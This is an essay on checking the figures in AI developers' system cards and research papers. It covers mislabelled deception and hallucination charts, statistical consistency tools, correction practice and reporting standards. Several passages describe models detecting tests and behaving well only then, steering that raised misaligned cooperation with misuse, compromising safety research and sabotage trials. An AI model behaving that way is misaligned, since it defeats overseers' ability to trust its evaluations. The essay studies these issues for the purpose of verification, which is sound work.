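When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a chart of how often its models were deceptive in a coding test. The bar for GPT-5 was labeled 50.0%, but it was shorter than the bar for an older model, o3, which was labeled 47.4%. OpenAI later corrected the 50.0% to 16.5%, which changed the result from slightly more deception than o3 to about a third as much.

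A reader could tell that the chart was wrong without knowing the true value. The bar's height suggested that the label was wrong, but a badly drawn bar was just as plausible until OpenAI explained the error.

The Mythos Preview card has a similar problem. Anthropic asked several models about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories, to see whether they would play along. The chart is captioned "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80.0%. But the text describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model and the most likely to push back.

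Two more charts in the same part of the card have the caption "Hallucination rate". They cover requests that need a tool the model doesn't have, and requests that refer to missing material such as an attachment. Mythos Preview again has the highest bars, although according to the text it hallucinated least. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card, treats the bars as rates of *not* hallucinating:

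| Model | Missing tools |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 84.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 26.0% |

This reading is almost certainly right. Anthropic says it chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so Opus 4.6 should do badly on them. If the bars showed hallucination rates, Opus 4.6 would be the best of these four models on prompts selected for its failures. Later coverage of the card for Claude Opus 4.7 also gives 84.8% for Mythos Preview and treats higher scores as better.

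GRIM can't show whether the labels are reversed. Each test had 500 prompts, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, and a rate and its complement, such as 84.8% and 15.2%, will always pass or fail together. The 35.1% for Opus 4.5 does fail the check, because it would require 175.5 prompts. The summary may contain a misreading of the chart, or Anthropic may have left out a prompt, since 175 out of 499 rounds to 35.1%.

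A reader who noticed the problem asked Opus 4.6 to look for issues in the card's charts, and it flagged both sets of labels.

Anthropic did not fix the captions in its revision of 8 April 2026, the day after publication. The wiki page mentions another revision on 14 April but not whether it changed the charts, so it is unclear whether or when Anthropic corrected them. The confusion has led at least one news article about Opus 4.7 to describe scores of around 90% on these tests as hallucination rates, which would mean that the model almost always made things up.

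Both companies' errors made their own new models look worse, so the errors are unlikely to have been deliberate. They were also easy to notice because they contradicted the companies' claims. An error that made a new model look slightly better would fit the surrounding text and might never be noticed. A checker should therefore be at least as careful with results that support the company's claims as with results that contradict them.

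### An interpretability result in the Opus 4.6 card

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and might behave well only for that reason. Anthropic used interpretability methods to look for this in Opus 4.6. It gave the model pairs of prompts, such as one describing it as "an AI undergoing testing" and one describing it as having a conversation with a user. It subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a *steering vector*, a pattern associated with recognising a test. It then suppressed that pattern during safety tests to see whether the model behaved worse.

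Suppressing one of the four vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects, as did control vectors made from unrelated sentences about things like trains. In three tests of more extreme behaviour, including blackmail, misalignment stayed close to zero.

Anthropic also tried to measure the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. It sampled 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from the model's response in the blackmail test. It then used an *activation oracle*, a model that describes activations in ordinary language, to interpret the activations at each token. If any of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness, Anthropic counted the model as aware. Unspoken awareness was very common by this measure, and remained fairly common after steering.

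An outsider can check only some of this passage:

| Detail | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Four steering vectors for test awareness | Yes. The list in the text and a chart caption agree |
| A reference to "Figure 6.Y.3" | Yes. No such figure exists, and the chart it means is 6.5.4.A |
| Steering increased misaligned behaviour | Partly. The text agrees with the caption, but recalculating the averages would require the transcripts' scores |
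| A steering strength of 0.1 was about the most that kept strange outputs negligible | No. This requires the model's weights |
| Unspoken awareness was "very high" before steering | No. This requires the activations and the oracle, and the text doesn't give the number of responses |

Outsiders can find only trivial errors here and cannot check the numbers that support the conclusion. Anthropic prints example sentence pairs and cites a public source for others, so researchers could try the same method on an open-weight model. This would test the method but not the result for Opus 4.6.

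The counting rule could produce many false positives. If the oracle wrongly mentioned testing for 1% of tokens, independently each time, then with 50 tokens about 40% of responses would count as aware even if the model suspected nothing. With a 5% error rate, about 92% would. The passage includes no false-alarm rate from conversations that were not tests, so the high level of unspoken awareness is hard to interpret.

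The drop after steering is better evidence, because Anthropic applied the same rule before and after. But steering directly changes the activations that the oracle interprets, so some of the drop could come from the oracle having less to detect rather than the model being less aware.

Other interpretability results in the card include even fewer details that a reader could check. To see how training had changed the model, Anthropic manually inspected the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had risen or fallen most. It gives examples and reports no particularly concerning patterns, but doesn't say in the text how many features it inspected. In the model welfare section, Anthropic estimates that a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes "in a non-spurious context". To verify this, a reader would need the number of episodes and the rule for deciding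 which activations were spurious.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods. Others required very large computing budgets or settings that the public version of the model does not offer.

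Simula found similar practices at the other two companies. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than they did about how its models compared with competitors' and about *contamination*, where test material gets into the training data. But it criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination.

A well-funded institute or government could repeat a test that requires a large budget. But if the test's settings are private, nobody outside the company can repeat it without the company's help. A developer could help by also reporting a score obtained with the public version, even if that score is lower.

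Simula's other main complaint is that the card's summaries are more reassuring than its results. It cites tests, reported in the card, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. A reader needs the underlying rates to judge this, because a sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

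Simula also concludes that the model and its safeguards had become worse at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In the card's summary, Anthropic (2026) instead highlights the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Both claims may be accurate, because Mythos 5 could beat every earlier model on one test and still be worse than one of them on others. In the same summary, Mythos 5 falls between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on agentic safety tests for coding and computer use. Anyone who repeats either claim should name the test and the model used for comparison.

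It also matters which version of the card a reader checks. Simula criticises a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed its safeguards against helping to develop rival frontier models. Its apps now send requests that trigger these safeguards to an Opus model and notify the user. Simula's criticism probably applies to the original safeguard, so a reader who checked it against the revised card could wrongly conclude that Simula was mistaken.

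## From a flagged error to a correction

The mismatched DeepSearchQA scores were still in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card after four rounds of corrections. To get an error like this corrected, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, tell the people who can fix it, and give them a chance to explain.

### Confirming the flag

Text extraction can garble a result, according to statcheck's website, so a checker should first find the result in the original PDF or web page and compare every character, including decimal points, minus signs and "<". Böschen suggests that authors may also swap numbers between two tests, so the checker should look at the neighbouring results too.

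The next step is to rule out innocent explanations. In an example from Nuijten, an article says that one group scored significantly higher than another, *t*(58) = 1.91, *p* < .05. The two-tailed p-value for that t-value and degrees of freedom is .061. Neither rounding alone nor a mistake in the degrees of freedom alone can explain the mismatch.

A one-tailed test would explain it, because the p-value would then be .031. The checker should look in the methods section, or in the study plan if there is one, for a prediction that this group would score higher. If the authors had predicted the opposite and correctly reported the much larger one-tailed p-value, statcheck would wrongly flag it, according to its manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*.

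If these checks don't rule out the error, the checker has to judge whether it changes a conclusion. The size of the mismatch is a poor guide, as Nuijten points out in *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, an Association for Psychological Science interview. A typo can create a large mismatch even when the result is sound, while a p-value of .06 printed as less than .05 is a small mismatch that may change the conclusion.

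Reading the conclusion drawn from the number is more informative. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (Etemady and Roettger, 2025) did this for 164 decision inconsistencies, 155 of which could be interpreted. In 132 of those (85%), the conclusion matched the printed p-value. In the other 23, it matched the recomputed value, so the printed p-value was probably a typo.

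Even some of the 132 cases may not have affected the article's main claim. The checker should ask how much of that claim would hold without the disputed result. For example, the mismatch in the Opus 4.6 card does not change which of the two setups ranks higher.

### Writing to the authors

Nuijten thinks most inconsistencies are probably innocent copying mistakes, so the first message should ask a question and not make an accusation. It should give the location, the numbers and the calculation, so that the authors can check the point in a minute or two. A message to Anthropic might read:

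> In the attached version of the Opus 4.6 card, the DeepSearchQA scores are 92.5% for the team of agents and 91.3% for the best single agent. The text gives the difference as 1.4 points, but the printed scores differ by 1.2, and rounding could raise that to at most 1.3. Is one of these numbers wrong, or did you calculate the difference another way?

The checker should keep the attached copy in case the authors replace the file, and should log the version and settings of any program that raised the flag.

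Authors may not reply, as Brown and Heathers found when they asked for data, so a first message should set a deadline. Four weeks seems reasonable for a research paper, but a checker might allow less time if people are relying on the flagged number for a safety decision.

The checker should publish the flag only then, and include the calculation, its assumptions, the version checked and any reply from the authors. In the note, the checker should say that the numbers conflict and leave the cause open unless the authors have explained it. If the flag turns out to be wrong, the checker should correct the note as prominently as it was published.

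### The PubPeer dispute

Psychologists learned the value of contacting authors before posting errors publicly from a dispute in 2016. Chris Hartgerink, then a PhD student at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on 50,845 psychology papers, by Hartgerink's own count, and posted a report on each one to PubPeer.

In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected mainly that Hartgerink had checked the papers without their authors' knowledge, that nobody had verified the results, and that the authors had no chance to comment before publication. The society also worried that false flags were hard to remove from PubPeer and would already have damaged a researcher's reputation by the time they were removed. Critics added that PubPeer was known for exposing forged data, so even a routine notice there could look like an accusation.

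The society wanted authors to have a chance to respond before anyone publicly flagged their papers, and it wanted false flags removed immediately. It also asked people not to use statcheck in research articles or on PubPeer until its error rates were known. It did not object to authors checking their own manuscripts.

Statcheck's developers and their colleagues replied within days in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016). They said they had already compared the program with manual checks, and argued that scientists should correct errors even if their tools are imperfect. They preferred open, impersonal discussion because their private letters to authors had led to no documented corrections.

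In a separate reply under the same title, Hartgerink (2016) pointed out that authors received an email when a report appeared and could comment on PubPeer themselves. One team had used its report to find wrong degrees of freedom and a typo, and a team member called the report a "great service". Hartgerink was also rescanning the papers with a newer version of statcheck, because the old one had misread a type of *t*-test as χ² in 151 of them.

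Those 151 papers are only 0.3% of the total, but other false alarms were probably much more common. Hartgerink's collection contained 688,112 test results. If statcheck flagged 9.7% of them, as in the earlier psychology study, it raised about 67,000 flags. In the program's validity study, between 2% and 43% of flags were false alarms, depending on the settings and the definition of an error. At those rates, roughly 1,400 to 29,000 of the flags on a public website would be false.

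The society was right that researchers should hear about flagged errors in their papers before the reports become public. The failure of private letters is a good reason to go public eventually, but not first. Hartgerink was already sending automatic emails, and sending them a month before the reports appeared would have taken little extra effort. The request to stop using statcheck in research was much less justified, because a study of thousands of papers can allow for false alarms without accusing anyone.

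PsychOpen, a publishing platform for psychology journals, uses the program in a way that avoids all three objections. Since the beginning of 2017 it has run statcheck on every research article it accepts, and it asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

### Brian Wansink's papers

The best-known retractions prompted by arithmetic checks began at about the same time. Brian Wansink ran Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, whose studies of eating habits got a lot of press coverage. In November 2016 he wrote a blog post praising a visiting researcher who had kept analysing data from a failed study at a pizza buffet until it produced several papers. The post alarmed many readers, because anyone who runs enough analyses will find some significant results by chance.

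Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nicholas Brown went through four of the resulting papers. Anaya had created GRIMMER, and Brown had co-created GRIM. The lab at first declined to share its data, but the three critics found about 150 inconsistencies from the printed numbers alone. Some means were impossible, and many test statistics did not fit the means and standard deviations beside them. The number of diners changed within and between papers, and some tests had more degrees of freedom than there were people in the sample.

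Critics then found problems in more of Wansink's work, and journals began correcting and retracting his papers. In September 2018, JAMA and its sister journals retracted six of his papers on one day, after Cornell said it could not vouch for the results without the original data. Cornell also announced that it had found academic misconduct and that Wansink was resigning. Journals have now retracted more than a dozen of his papers.

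Arithmetic checks started this process, but they could not establish misconduct and would have missed some of the worst errors. One of the retracted papers reported that the children in its experiment were 8 to 11 years old when they were actually 3 to 5, an error that no calculation would have revealed.

The critics read the four papers closely rather than running an automatic scan, and they listed each problem, so anyone could check their claims one by one.

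### Does checking before publication work?

Nuijten and Wicherts compared two journals that had made statcheck part of peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Their preregistered study covered more than 7,000 articles, containing over 147,000 test results, from before and after the first two journals adopted statcheck.

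Both inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies fell faster at the journals that used statcheck than at the comparison journals. The comparison matters because reporting may have been improving everywhere, which would have reduced errors at all four journals regardless of statcheck. The study's abstract describes the decline as "considerably steeper" at the statcheck journals but does not give a percentage.

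Nuijten and Wicherts describe this as preliminary support for the program. Caution is warranted because the journals chose to adopt statcheck, and editors who care about reporting errors may have made other changes at the same time. Each group also had only two journals, so an unrelated change at one of them could have strongly affected the comparison, however many p-values that journal published.

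Another difficulty is that statcheck was both the treatment and the measure of success. An author can clear a flag by changing the p-value to match the test statistic without finding out which was wrong, or by moving the result to a table, where statcheck usually misses it. Either change would lower the measured error rate without making the paper more accurate.

Even so, statcheck probably caused much of the fall, because showing authors their mismatches before publication is a direct way to reduce them. Less direct policies seem less effective. An open-data policy, for example, makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to check for them. The *Journal of Memory and Language* introduced such a policy in 2018, and Etemady and Roettger found no apparent effect on the journal's rate of inconsistent p-values.

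### Paying people to look

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays people to look for errors in scientific papers. It is modelled on the *bug bounty*, a reward that software companies offer to anyone who finds a security flaw. The University of Bern's *ERROR* lists a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs for February 2024 to January 2028.

Reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs for checking an influential paper and its data and code, according to Slashdot's *Pay Researchers To Spot Errors in Published Papers*. They also get a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, depending on how serious the errors are. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* lists what counts as an error, including mistakes in code, inaccurate citations and analyses that do not support the conclusions. Authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

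The first review shows how hard it is to remove every error from a paper. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* includes interviews with the reviewer, Russell Poldrack, and the author, Jan Wessel, whose paper included a survey of how other researchers had set up a common experiment. Poldrack checked 10% of the surveyed papers and found that some values had been copied wrongly. He also found a coding mistake in a figure and some papers that the survey had missed. None of these errors changed the results.

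Wessel then had trainees recheck every paper in the survey. They found more mistakes and made new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that an error remained because both Wessel and a trainee had made it. The journal's editor decided that the errors did not warrant a correction.

Elson (2025), who leads ERROR, reported in *The ERROR project* that the programme had published four reviews by July 2025, one of which found a major error affecting a core conclusion. With so few papers, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

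The papers are not a random sample either. ERROR needs the authors' consent, and in its first few months only 13 of almost 60 invited teams agreed. Wessel had gone to college with Elson, and they discussed which paper to submit. Authors who doubt their own work or have lost their data are presumably less likely to volunteer, so the programme may underestimate how common serious errors are.

Progress has also been slow. Elson hopes to publish about 100 reviews in four years, which would have required more than three a month from July 2025 on. If ERROR spent its whole budget on 100 reviews, each would cost 2,500 francs, thousands of times as much as an automated check. But the reviewers can find errors in code and data that a program reading only the paper would miss.

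### Who could do this for interpretability

Interpretability researchers publish much of their work as preprints and forum posts, which have no editor to contact. Authors can correct a preprint within days, much faster than a journal issues a correction, but nobody is responsible for asking them to. Readers of the old version may never hear about the change.

Criticisms and failed replications are also hard to find. Lan and colleagues point out that they are scattered across Discord servers, Twitter threads and private messages, where newcomers may not see them and owners can delete them. They propose collecting them on one platform for *continuous reviewing*, in which researchers can comment on a study or add to it at any time after publication. The platform would host replications, negative results and unfinished experiments that are too small for a paper, with their code.

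Researchers would also propose guidelines on the platform, such as running a particular test before claiming to have found a circuit. Others could use the experiments stored there to argue for or against each guideline. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision.

The most original part of the proposal is a system that would link each claim to the specific plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone showed that one of these was wrong, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone following it. System cards could use something similar. The Claude Opus 5 card relies on the risk assessment of Claude Fable 5, so its readers would be alerted if that assessment were corrected.

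Parts of a correction process already exist. Researchers discuss each other's work on the forum LessWrong, and ARBOR, a project from David Bau's lab, lets them share partial results and find collaborators. Lan and colleagues also mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. That project comes closest to the checking described here. None of these is responsible for making sure that an author hears about an error and fixes it.

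The platform's main obstacle is effort. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users and that they have not yet recruited any. Checking someone else's table takes time that a researcher could spend on a new paper, and it brings little prestige. They propose crediting small contributions on public profiles, as GitHub does for programmers, but this would help only if employers and funders took the profiles seriously. ERROR pays people instead, which is simpler and does not depend on a new kind of reputation becoming valuable.

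Another objection is that shared standards could discourage unusual research. This is a reasonable concern about rules for choosing methods, but it hardly applies to correcting errors, because no research programme depends on a table with incorrect totals.

False confidence is a more serious risk. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a study as rigorous because it has passed a checklist, but their plan to estimate the probability of each claim could also create false confidence. Suppose a claim depends on ten independent assumptions. The chance that all ten are true is about 60% if each is 95% likely, but about 35% if each is 90% likely. Few people could say whether an assumption such as "these prompts are representative" deserves 90% or 95%, so the final number would look far more precise than it is. Lan and colleagues would have people verify the estimates, but those people would face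 the same difficulty. A plain list of what each claim depends on would be more useful and much easier to maintain.

Correcting errors does not require a new platform. Conferences that already offer authors an AI review could add arithmetic checks and send the results privately before publication, as PsychOpen does. For influential work that is already public, a small paid programme could follow ERROR's model. At 2,500 francs each, 20 reviews would cost 50,000 francs. Reviewers could often start without materials from the authors, because many interpretability studies use public models and code and need relatively little computing power. They should still write to the authors before publishing what they find.

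## Reporting rules that make safety claims checkable

Statcheck relies on psychologists reporting their results in APA format. AI developers have no such format for safety claims, so outsiders can check only what each developer happens to print. Seven rules would help:

| What to report | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Counts and denominators | Whether each percentage is possible and correct |
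| Raw scores beside averages and normalised scores | Whether the summary follows from the scores |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | Whether the interval fits the runs, and whether a difference could be noise |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Whether two results concern the same system |
| Every specification tried | Whether the headline result is typical or the best of many |
| Results as a data file | Everything above, automatically and without rounding |
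| Dated corrections | Which version of a number a later document relied on |

Most of this is information that the developer already has. A company can't calculate a refusal rate without first counting the refusals.

### What the rules would catch

Several papers that call for better reporting illustrate the rules. Evaluation Cards, the common format for test results mentioned earlier, uses software to recognise when two sources refer to the same model, benchmark or metric. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each type by hand and report accuracies of 98.3%, 77.4% and 86.7%. With 200 names, every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.5%, so none of the three is possible. They may have left out names for which the software found no match, and printing the counts would have shown whether they did.

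Raw scores can also help readers work out why a summary is wrong. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on nine points, such as whether each report stated its assumptions. Readers can find errors in its averages only because it also gives the individual scores. Two reports by government AI safety institutes each have scores that add up to 11, an average of 1.22, but the table gives 1.25. The table also gives the average for assumptions as 0.56, when it should be 0.60. Both errors probably come from leaving out the assumptions scores for those two reports, which gives 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 for each report and 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56 for assumptions.

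The number of runs limits how far apart the results can be. In *n* runs, the best possible score is:

mean + standard deviation × (*n* − 1) ÷ √*n*

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Their sample text describes a made-up model with a mean score of 47.3%, a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a best run of 68.8%. One passage puts the number of runs at ten, while a table with the same mean has five. With five runs, the best score could be at most about 62%, so only ten is possible. (The examples may not all describe the same imaginary test.)

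A missing model version can make two correct results look contradictory. Reuel and colleagues found that Hugging Face had reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while another organisation, Arcadia Impact, had reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

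The choice of test format can hide a difference between two models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI had its models pick one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had the models identify every correct answer, which is harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's numbers may be accurate, but a reader who saw only those would conclude that the newer model was no better at this task.

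Data files are useful partly because they can give unrounded scores. One record in the Evaluation Cards collection lists a score of 0.8434343434 for the model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions. This equals 167/198 to ten decimal places, so it is consistent with a single run of the full test. A rounded score of 84% could have meant either 166 or 167 correct answers.

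### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a developer writes that "deception features were rarely active" during safety tests. No result could prove this wrong, because a reader doesn't know which features it covers, what counts as active, or how often is rare. A version that can be checked might look like this (the numbers are invented):

> Before testing, we chose 12 deception features from the layer-20 sparse autoencoder and listed them in the attached file. We call a response active if any of the 12 features exceeds 0.5 on any token. For the model version of 14 September, 18 of 1,200 responses were active (1.5%, 95% interval 0.6–2.5%). The 1,200 responses came from 400 prompts run three times each, and the three runs had 7, 5 and 6 active responses. Thresholds of 0.25 and 1.0 gave 41 and 6 active responses. At 0.5, 164 of 200 responses known to be deceptive were active, and 9 of 1,000 responses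 known to be honest were active.

A reader can now confirm that 18 out of 1,200 is 1.5%, that the three runs add up to 18, and that stricter thresholds give fewer active responses. Someone with the same autoencoder could also rerun the measurement.

The last sentence of the rewritten claim matters most. The features were active on 82% of deceptive responses and 0.9% of honest ones, so false alarms alone could account for more than half of the 1.5%. If the features behave the same way in the tests, the share of deceptive responses is about:

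(1.5% − 0.9%) ÷ (82% − 0.9%) = 0.7%

Replacing 1.5% with the two ends of the 95% interval gives results from 0% to about 2%. "Rarely active" would have described the data fairly, but a reader would have learned very little from it about how often the model was deceptive.

Some claims are never put into words, and it is hard to hold a publisher to a claim that readers have to infer from a table. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that a model still performs as well as the original after developers have shrunk it to run more cheaply. Many of these claims set no limit on how much worse the smaller model might be. In six model cards from one publisher, all with the same underlying evidence, three stated the claim in a sentence, two just put the scores side by side, and one had only a table cell.

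### Zero events in 300 trials

Safety claims are often about things that did not happen. Suppose a developer reports that a model never attempted sabotage in 300 trials. If its true rate of sabotage is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^300:

| True rate | Chance of no sabotage in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

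A model that attempts sabotage in one trial out of 200 would therefore pass this test more than a fifth of the time. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing nothing falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The *rule of three* approximates the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 attempts in a million similar tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials with no attempts.

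The limit is higher if the trials are not independent. If the 300 trials were 30 prompts run ten times each, and the model always responded the same way to a given prompt, the developer would have only 30 independent results and the limit would be 9.5%. Missed cases also raise the limit, to about 1.7% for 300 independent trials if the monitor catches only 60% of attempts. A developer should therefore report "0 of 300, from 30 prompts run ten times each", along with the monitor's recall on known examples.

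None of this helps with prompts unlike those in the test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that laws and policies now call for assurances that no behavioural test can provide, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in all 30,000 trials and differently afterwards. The count is still worth reporting because it shows how narrow the evidence is.

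### How much is missing now

In June 2026 Reuel and colleagues divided their collection of public test results into 50,461 records, one for each combination of model, benchmark and metric. They found that 48,698 of the records (96.5%) lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For most tests, the only basic settings were the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the maximum length of its output. Tests of agents also required a plan and the limits placed on the agent, but no record of an agent test included either.

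For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

The 96.5% figure covers only what was entered in the database. A setting printed in an appendix counts as missing if nobody entered it, so developers may disclose somewhat more than the figure suggests. The figure also measures whether someone could rerun a test, not whether the printed numbers can be checked against each other. Readers can't check a score against a temperature setting, and a record can include every basic setting but omit the number of questions, which they could use to check it.

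Comparing independent reports of the same result could also reveal errors, but 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had only one reporter. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%).

The 51.9% figure is a good reason to ask for settings, but it isn't an error rate. It comes from a small and unusual part of the collection. Reuel and colleagues also report a rate of 7.2% across all of the roughly 900 combinations with more than one reporter, but most of those probably had no metric in common, so their scores could not have diverged. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and two runs of the same model on a short test can easily differ by that much. The software identified benchmarks correctly only about three quarters of the time, so some of the disagreements may be between different tests.

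By November 2026, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the home page of the EvalEval Coalition's live collection, showed lower figures of 78% for results that lacked a setting and 21% for comparable scores that diverged between reporters. The drop may not reflect better reporting, because the coalition had changed which settings it counts and the collection had grown to 134,652 records.

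In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs standardized tests on many models. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims were the least verifiable, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

The overall percentages correspond to 157 and 83 claims. The abstract doesn't give the number of safety claims, but the smallest group that fits both percentages is 57, with 15 well supported and 16 unsubstantiated. If there were only 57, the 26.3% that were well supported would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. It is plausible that safety claims are less well supported than others, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The ratings also depend on what Mahule counted as good support.

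### Four reporting standards compared

Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards, McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM, and Evaluation Cards are all attempts to standardise what evaluators report. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a fourth, which has a confusingly similar name to Evaluation Cards but is a short summary of one model's results. Only some of the fields in these standards would help someone look for contradictions:

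| Standard | Fields that allow a consistency check | Fields that mainly describe |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Number of questions, scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions, human scores | Threat the test is meant to measure, sample question, graders' qualifications, prompting methods |
| Audit Cards | Few | Who did the audit, their access and pay, assumptions, limitations, outside review |
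| EvalCards | Scores with their metric and prompting method, which readers can compare with other documents | Languages, types of input, outside risk assessments |
| Evaluation Cards | The same score from different reporters, with the settings each used | Purpose of the benchmark, intended uses, known limitations |

STREAM is the most useful of the four for checking arithmetic. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Information counts only if it appears in the model report itself, so a checker doesn't have to look for the denominator in another paper.

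STREAM's main limitation is that it covers only question-and-answer benchmarks and similar tasks on chemical and biological risks. It leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. Extending it to interpretability would require extra fields for the raw scores behind a faithfulness figure and for the rule for calling a feature active.

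Dhar and colleagues ask for much less in their EvalCard, which has no required field for the number of questions, the number of runs or the uncertainty. Applying GRIM would therefore usually require information from elsewhere. The EvalCard's best feature is a procedure for challenging a claim. Developers would link to a submission form, name the team responsible for replying, and publish deadlines. Confirmed problems would lead to a correction or further tests, the step most often missing when an outsider finds an error.

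The descriptive fields still matter because they can disclose facts that no calculation can reveal, such as that a company paid its own evaluators or gave them a weaker version of the model. Audit Cards are the best of the four at bringing out such facts. But a developer could complete every field of an Audit Card without giving readers enough information to check any percentage in the report.

### Signs of adoption

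There is more evidence of interest in STREAM than of its use. Reed and colleagues checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against it, but all three date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

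None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last is especially important for a safety claim, because an evaluation doesn't really test whether a model is safe if no score would have led the company to call it dangerous.

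The developers could improve their reporting a lot by copying each other. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse.

The shared collection behind Evaluation Cards is growing quickly, and holds about 230,000 results according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the collection, lets contributors copy their results to Hugging Face and gives a verified mark to organisations that submit through their own account. The mark confirms who submitted a result, but not that the result is correct. Third parties supplied 92% of the records on the November home page, so the growth is little evidence of whether developers have changed their habits.

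Governments have started to give similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED) with guidance from a group of government AI safety institutes, recommends that evaluators specify the configuration they tested and report uncertainty and possible sources of error. Developers can ignore this advice without penalty.

### What the law requires

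The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring records that someone could check. It requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, this includes the testing procedures, the data and metrics used, and test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". An inspector could use the logs to recount the results instead of relying on the reported percentages.

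The annex is less helpful for interpretability. Mahale quotes two other points from the text as amended in July 2026, which require the system's "general logic" and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. A provider could satisfy both with a description that contains no numbers. Mahale proposes letting a provider file an explanation only if at least 80% of defensible specifications lead to it, or 95% for a stricter authority. In Mahale's own study, no explanation reached 80%.

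The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The documentation goes to the authorities and does not have to be published, so any benefit to outsiders will be indirect. A general-purpose language model is also not automatically a high-risk system. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing, but not to publish the counts behind their results.

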